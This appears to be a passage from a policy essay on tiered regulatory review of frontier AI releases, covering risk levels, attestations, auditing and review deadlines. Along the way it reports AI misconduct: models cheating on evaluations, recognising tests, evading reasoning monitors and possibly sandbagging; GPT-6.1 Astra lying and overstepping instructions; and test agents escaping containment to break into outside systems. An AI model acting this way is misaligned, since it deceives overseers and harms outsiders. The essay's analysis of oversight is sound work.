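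OpenAI, by contrast, says Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests. Both findings could be right, since a model might refuse to help a criminal but exceed its instructions on a legitimate job. A regulator therefore has to compare a new model with the old one on each kind of failure, not only on overall safety.

### Risk levels work better, with gaps

Sorting by risk level gives the most useful results of the four rules. It would have sent GPT-6 Astra to full review as the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. It would have done the same with GPT-6.2 Astra, a point upgrade launched on 17 November, because it is the first OpenAI release to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, is below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra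 in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), so the rule can separate two models that share a version number.

But OpenAI defines these levels and decides when a model reaches them. The levels are also based on capabilities, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed despite its poor behavior. And the rule stops working once a developer reaches the top level. thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has no cybersecurity level above Critical. Its later models therefore cannot cross a new threshold, however much better they become at hacking.

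### Three readings for one model

An attestation is only as good as the measurements behind it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR (2026) counted such attempts:

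| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a developer's board had to certify that the model's time horizon was under 24 hours, the statement would be true under METR's standard method and false under the other two. An actuary's estimate can also depend on debatable choices, but the highest of these three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust.

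METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may be sound, but it is not fully independent because it relies in part on the developer's own figures.

The contract also limited METR's independence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report, and the company could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

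### When a model notices the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users, or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous skills. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

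The formula for unsound products in the section on actuaries and boards shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of models have a serious fault, and the evaluator signs for every model that passes. If tests reveal 90% of the faults, about 1.1% of the signed models are faulty. If models often recognize the tests and only 30% of the faults appear, the figure rises to 7.2%, even though the evaluator signs honestly in both cases.

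An evaluation that finds few problems can even be a reason to worry. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behavior too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would have to consider whether they had become safer or had learned to avoid detection. According to a change log for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

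Evaluators may also disagree. In OpenAI's own tests of biological skills, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower on one set and slightly higher on another. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found some gains and some losses. In cybersecurity, AISI placed the model at the frontier, but the testing firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model deliberately underperformed on some biological tests. The scores alone cannot prove this, since the evaluators may have measured different skills. Either way, a developer could truthfully cite one test as evidence that its model was no more dangerous than the last, even if another test suggested that it was.

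### What a board or an evaluator could sign

Some statements about a model are much easier to check than others:

| Statement | Who could sign it | How someone else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The released model is the version that was tested | A named officer | Compare the files |
| The company ran every agreed test and reported the failures | An officer and a board committee | Inspect the test records |
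| The model scored below a set limit on a particular test | An outside evaluator | Repeat the test |
| The safeguards are on for all customers without special approval | An officer | Try to misuse the product, and inspect its settings |
| The model will not cause serious harm | Nobody, with present evidence | Wait, and look for harm |

The first four statements resemble an insurance officer's certificate that a policy meets a checklist. The last is more like an actuary's promise that premiums will never need to rise, but it rests on less evidence. An actuary who prices car insurance has years of claims data. AI developers have recorded few serious incidents, and those came from models with different abilities and safeguards, so no one can use them to calculate a reliable yearly rate of serious harm.

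AI evaluation is also not a licensed profession, so no professional body can stop a careless evaluator from working. A developer's directors have legal duties to the company, which gives them a reason to read a statement before approving it. But like Equitable Life's directors, they might depend on the people whose work they approve.

Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. A developer usually publishes enough for others to check a general knowledge score, but may publish only a summary of the evidence that a model cannot help build weapons. Some of this secrecy is justified, because the test materials could help an attacker. They propose letting approved reviewers see sensitive evidence in confidence. If that is impossible, the developer can still make the claim but cannot use it to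 justify a release. A regulator could apply the same principle to attestations.

### The reply from AI auditing

Supporters of auditing accept many of these criticisms and argue for better checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information verify developers' claims. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models, protects its systems and makes safety decisions.

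They define four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. Level 2 gives auditors more access and is the near-term goal for leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a certificate issued today could not rule out such deception.

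Because there is no established profession of AI auditors, the proposal also includes an accreditation program that would set their qualifications. An "auditor of auditors", modeled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, could withdraw accreditation from those who did poor work. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job with a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

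Each audit finding would state the assumptions it depends on and would lapse when they no longer held. This suits AI better than an annual certificate. Suppose an auditor confirms in March that a model has no internet access. If the developer adds a web browser in April, the finding expires at once, even if the model is unchanged.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing. Their plan would improve independence, access and discipline, which are weak in current practice. It would not by itself settle which of METR's three readings is right, or reveal how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluators to make its disclosure law work, so a regulator could not yet assume that enough qualified auditors exist.

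### Thirty days against a seven-week lead

The US executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. That is fast by insurance standards, but the median time a model leads Epoch AI's index is about 49 days, so a 30-day delay would use up about 61% of the typical lead. GPT-4's record run at the top, which *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) highlights, was exceptional.

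A novelty test could shorten the leading developer's head start. Suppose one developer finishes a leading model on day 0 and a rival finishes an equally good one on day 49. If both wait 30 days for review, the first keeps its 49-day lead. But if the rival's model counts as familiar because the first is already on sale, the rival can release it immediately, and the lead shrinks to 19 days. Developers would then have a reason to let someone else release first.

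The delay would be shorter if reviewers started work during the developer's own final tests, but they may still need more than 30 days. METR could not get a robust time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and another month would not necessarily have helped. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that its proposed independent assessors would make the government's process take more time and resources, but considers the increase manageable.

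Releases can also overlap. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna within the same month, and was planning GPT-6.1 Astra for the following month. If each model needed 30 days of full review, a replacement could have arrived while reviewers were still studying the previous model.

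### Harm before release

Even an instant and perfect review at launch would not have prevented the most serious AI incident of July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools) escaped the test environment, compromised outside accounts and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 1,000 agents were involved, according to Eastern Eye.

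Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, a regulator could have examined those products, correctly found their safeguards adequate and still missed the danger, because the agents being tested ran without the same safeguards.

Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, according to Engadget. An AI model connected to the internet can harm outsiders while its developer is still finding out what it can do, whereas an unsold insurance policy cannot harm a customer and a medical device in a laboratory is unlikely to injure people elsewhere.

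Advance review may even require some of this exposure. To learn whether a model is good at hacking, evaluators may need to turn off its refusals and give it tools. They therefore need to secure the test environment before they start, as a laboratory checks its containment before handling a dangerous virus. An outside inspector could check the network restrictions, the monitoring and the means of shutting the agents down.

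Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. This would impose control long before release, but a ban on all training could block work that poses little danger. A narrower rule could apply when a developer first gives a powerful model access to tools, a network or the developer's own research systems.

### The best case for tiers

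The case for an expedited track is strongest for minor updates released between major models. In 2025 METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" for the two threats it considered, AI research automation and models operating outside human control. It found no important changes to what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded. Such changes are better signs of novelty than a model's version number because they could change the risk.

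OpenAI has also treated some updates as small additions to an existing record. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as largely the same as before. If that is true, a reviewer who has already studied those measures would learn little by starting again.

Reviewers are scarce, and sorting releases could save much of their time. Suppose a team has time for 12 full reviews a year, and developers release 40 models and updates in that year. If a short review takes an eighth as long as a full one, the team can fully review 8 releases and give the other 32 short reviews (8 + 32 ÷ 8 = 12).

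Developers and reviewers could also agree in advance on a range of permitted changes, as FDA does for medical software. Suppose a reviewer has fully examined a model and agrees that its updates must stay within the user's instructions in at least 98% of test tasks and score no more than 60 on a hacking test. The developer must not add tools or weaken safeguards. With invented results, three updates would go as follows:

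| Update | Stays within instructions | Hacking score | Tools and safeguards | Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster version | 99% | 58 | Unchanged | Expedited |
| Version that works longer without help | 95% | 59 | Unchanged | Full |
| Same model with a web browser | 98% | 60 | New tool | Full |

The second update resembles GPT-6.1 Astra, which finished more work but stayed within its limits less often. A fixed minimum catches this kind of decline even if the update looks familiar. Reviewers would have to keep some test tasks secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train models to do well on the test without improving their behavior elsewhere.

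### The case against tiers, and a design that survives it

Critics can reply that a small update may produce a large change in risk, and that nobody knows in advance which update it will be. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, made a large jump on a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small AI system, according to thezvi. Developers also have a commercial reason to choose the tests and comparisons that lead to the fast track. These objections rule out an exemption based on a model's name or on the developer's word, but they leave room for a narrower system:

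1. Before a developer runs a frontier model with dangerous tools, or uses it widely inside the company, an outside inspector checks the containment. Familiar models get no exemption.

2. The reviewer decides the track. A developer can apply for expedited review, but the reviewer can refuse it or withdraw it later. Vishwarupe and colleagues likewise let reviewers overrule an author's choice of tier.

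3. A release gets full review if it reaches a new risk level or falls outside an agreed range of changes. The range covers training, tools, safeguards and customers. Reviewers compare the release with the last fully reviewed model, as well as with the previous version. If the measurements are too uncertain to settle the matter, the release counts as new.

4. Every release goes through the same tests for alignment and dangerous abilities. The expedited track saves reviewers from repeating the whole examination, but the developer cannot skip a test.

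5. A named officer certifies the version, the tests and the safeguards. For a full review, an outside evaluator also reports the results, and the developer has no power to block the conclusions. Neither has to certify that the model is safe.

6. Findings lapse when the facts behind them change. After release, auditors check a sample of expedited models, and the regulator can restrict a model that fails.

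Expedited reviews could have a short deadline, with approval by default if the reviewer does not respond. Default approval would be hard to justify for a model that reaches a new risk level, because the most dangerous models could then be approved just because a busy regulator missed the deadline. For these models, the regulator could instead aim to finish within 30 days and give written reasons for any extension, so that the developer would at least know why it was waiting.

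Under this design, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would go to full review because they reached new risk levels. GPT-5.6 Sol would too, because METR's measurements varied too much to establish its capabilities. GPT-6.1 Astra would leave the fast track as soon as OpenAI reported the failed tests. If OpenAI concealed them, the reviewers would depend on a later audit or a whistleblower to discover them. The fast track would mainly serve cheaper versions, small fixes and updates like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, leaving the reviewers more time for the flagship models.
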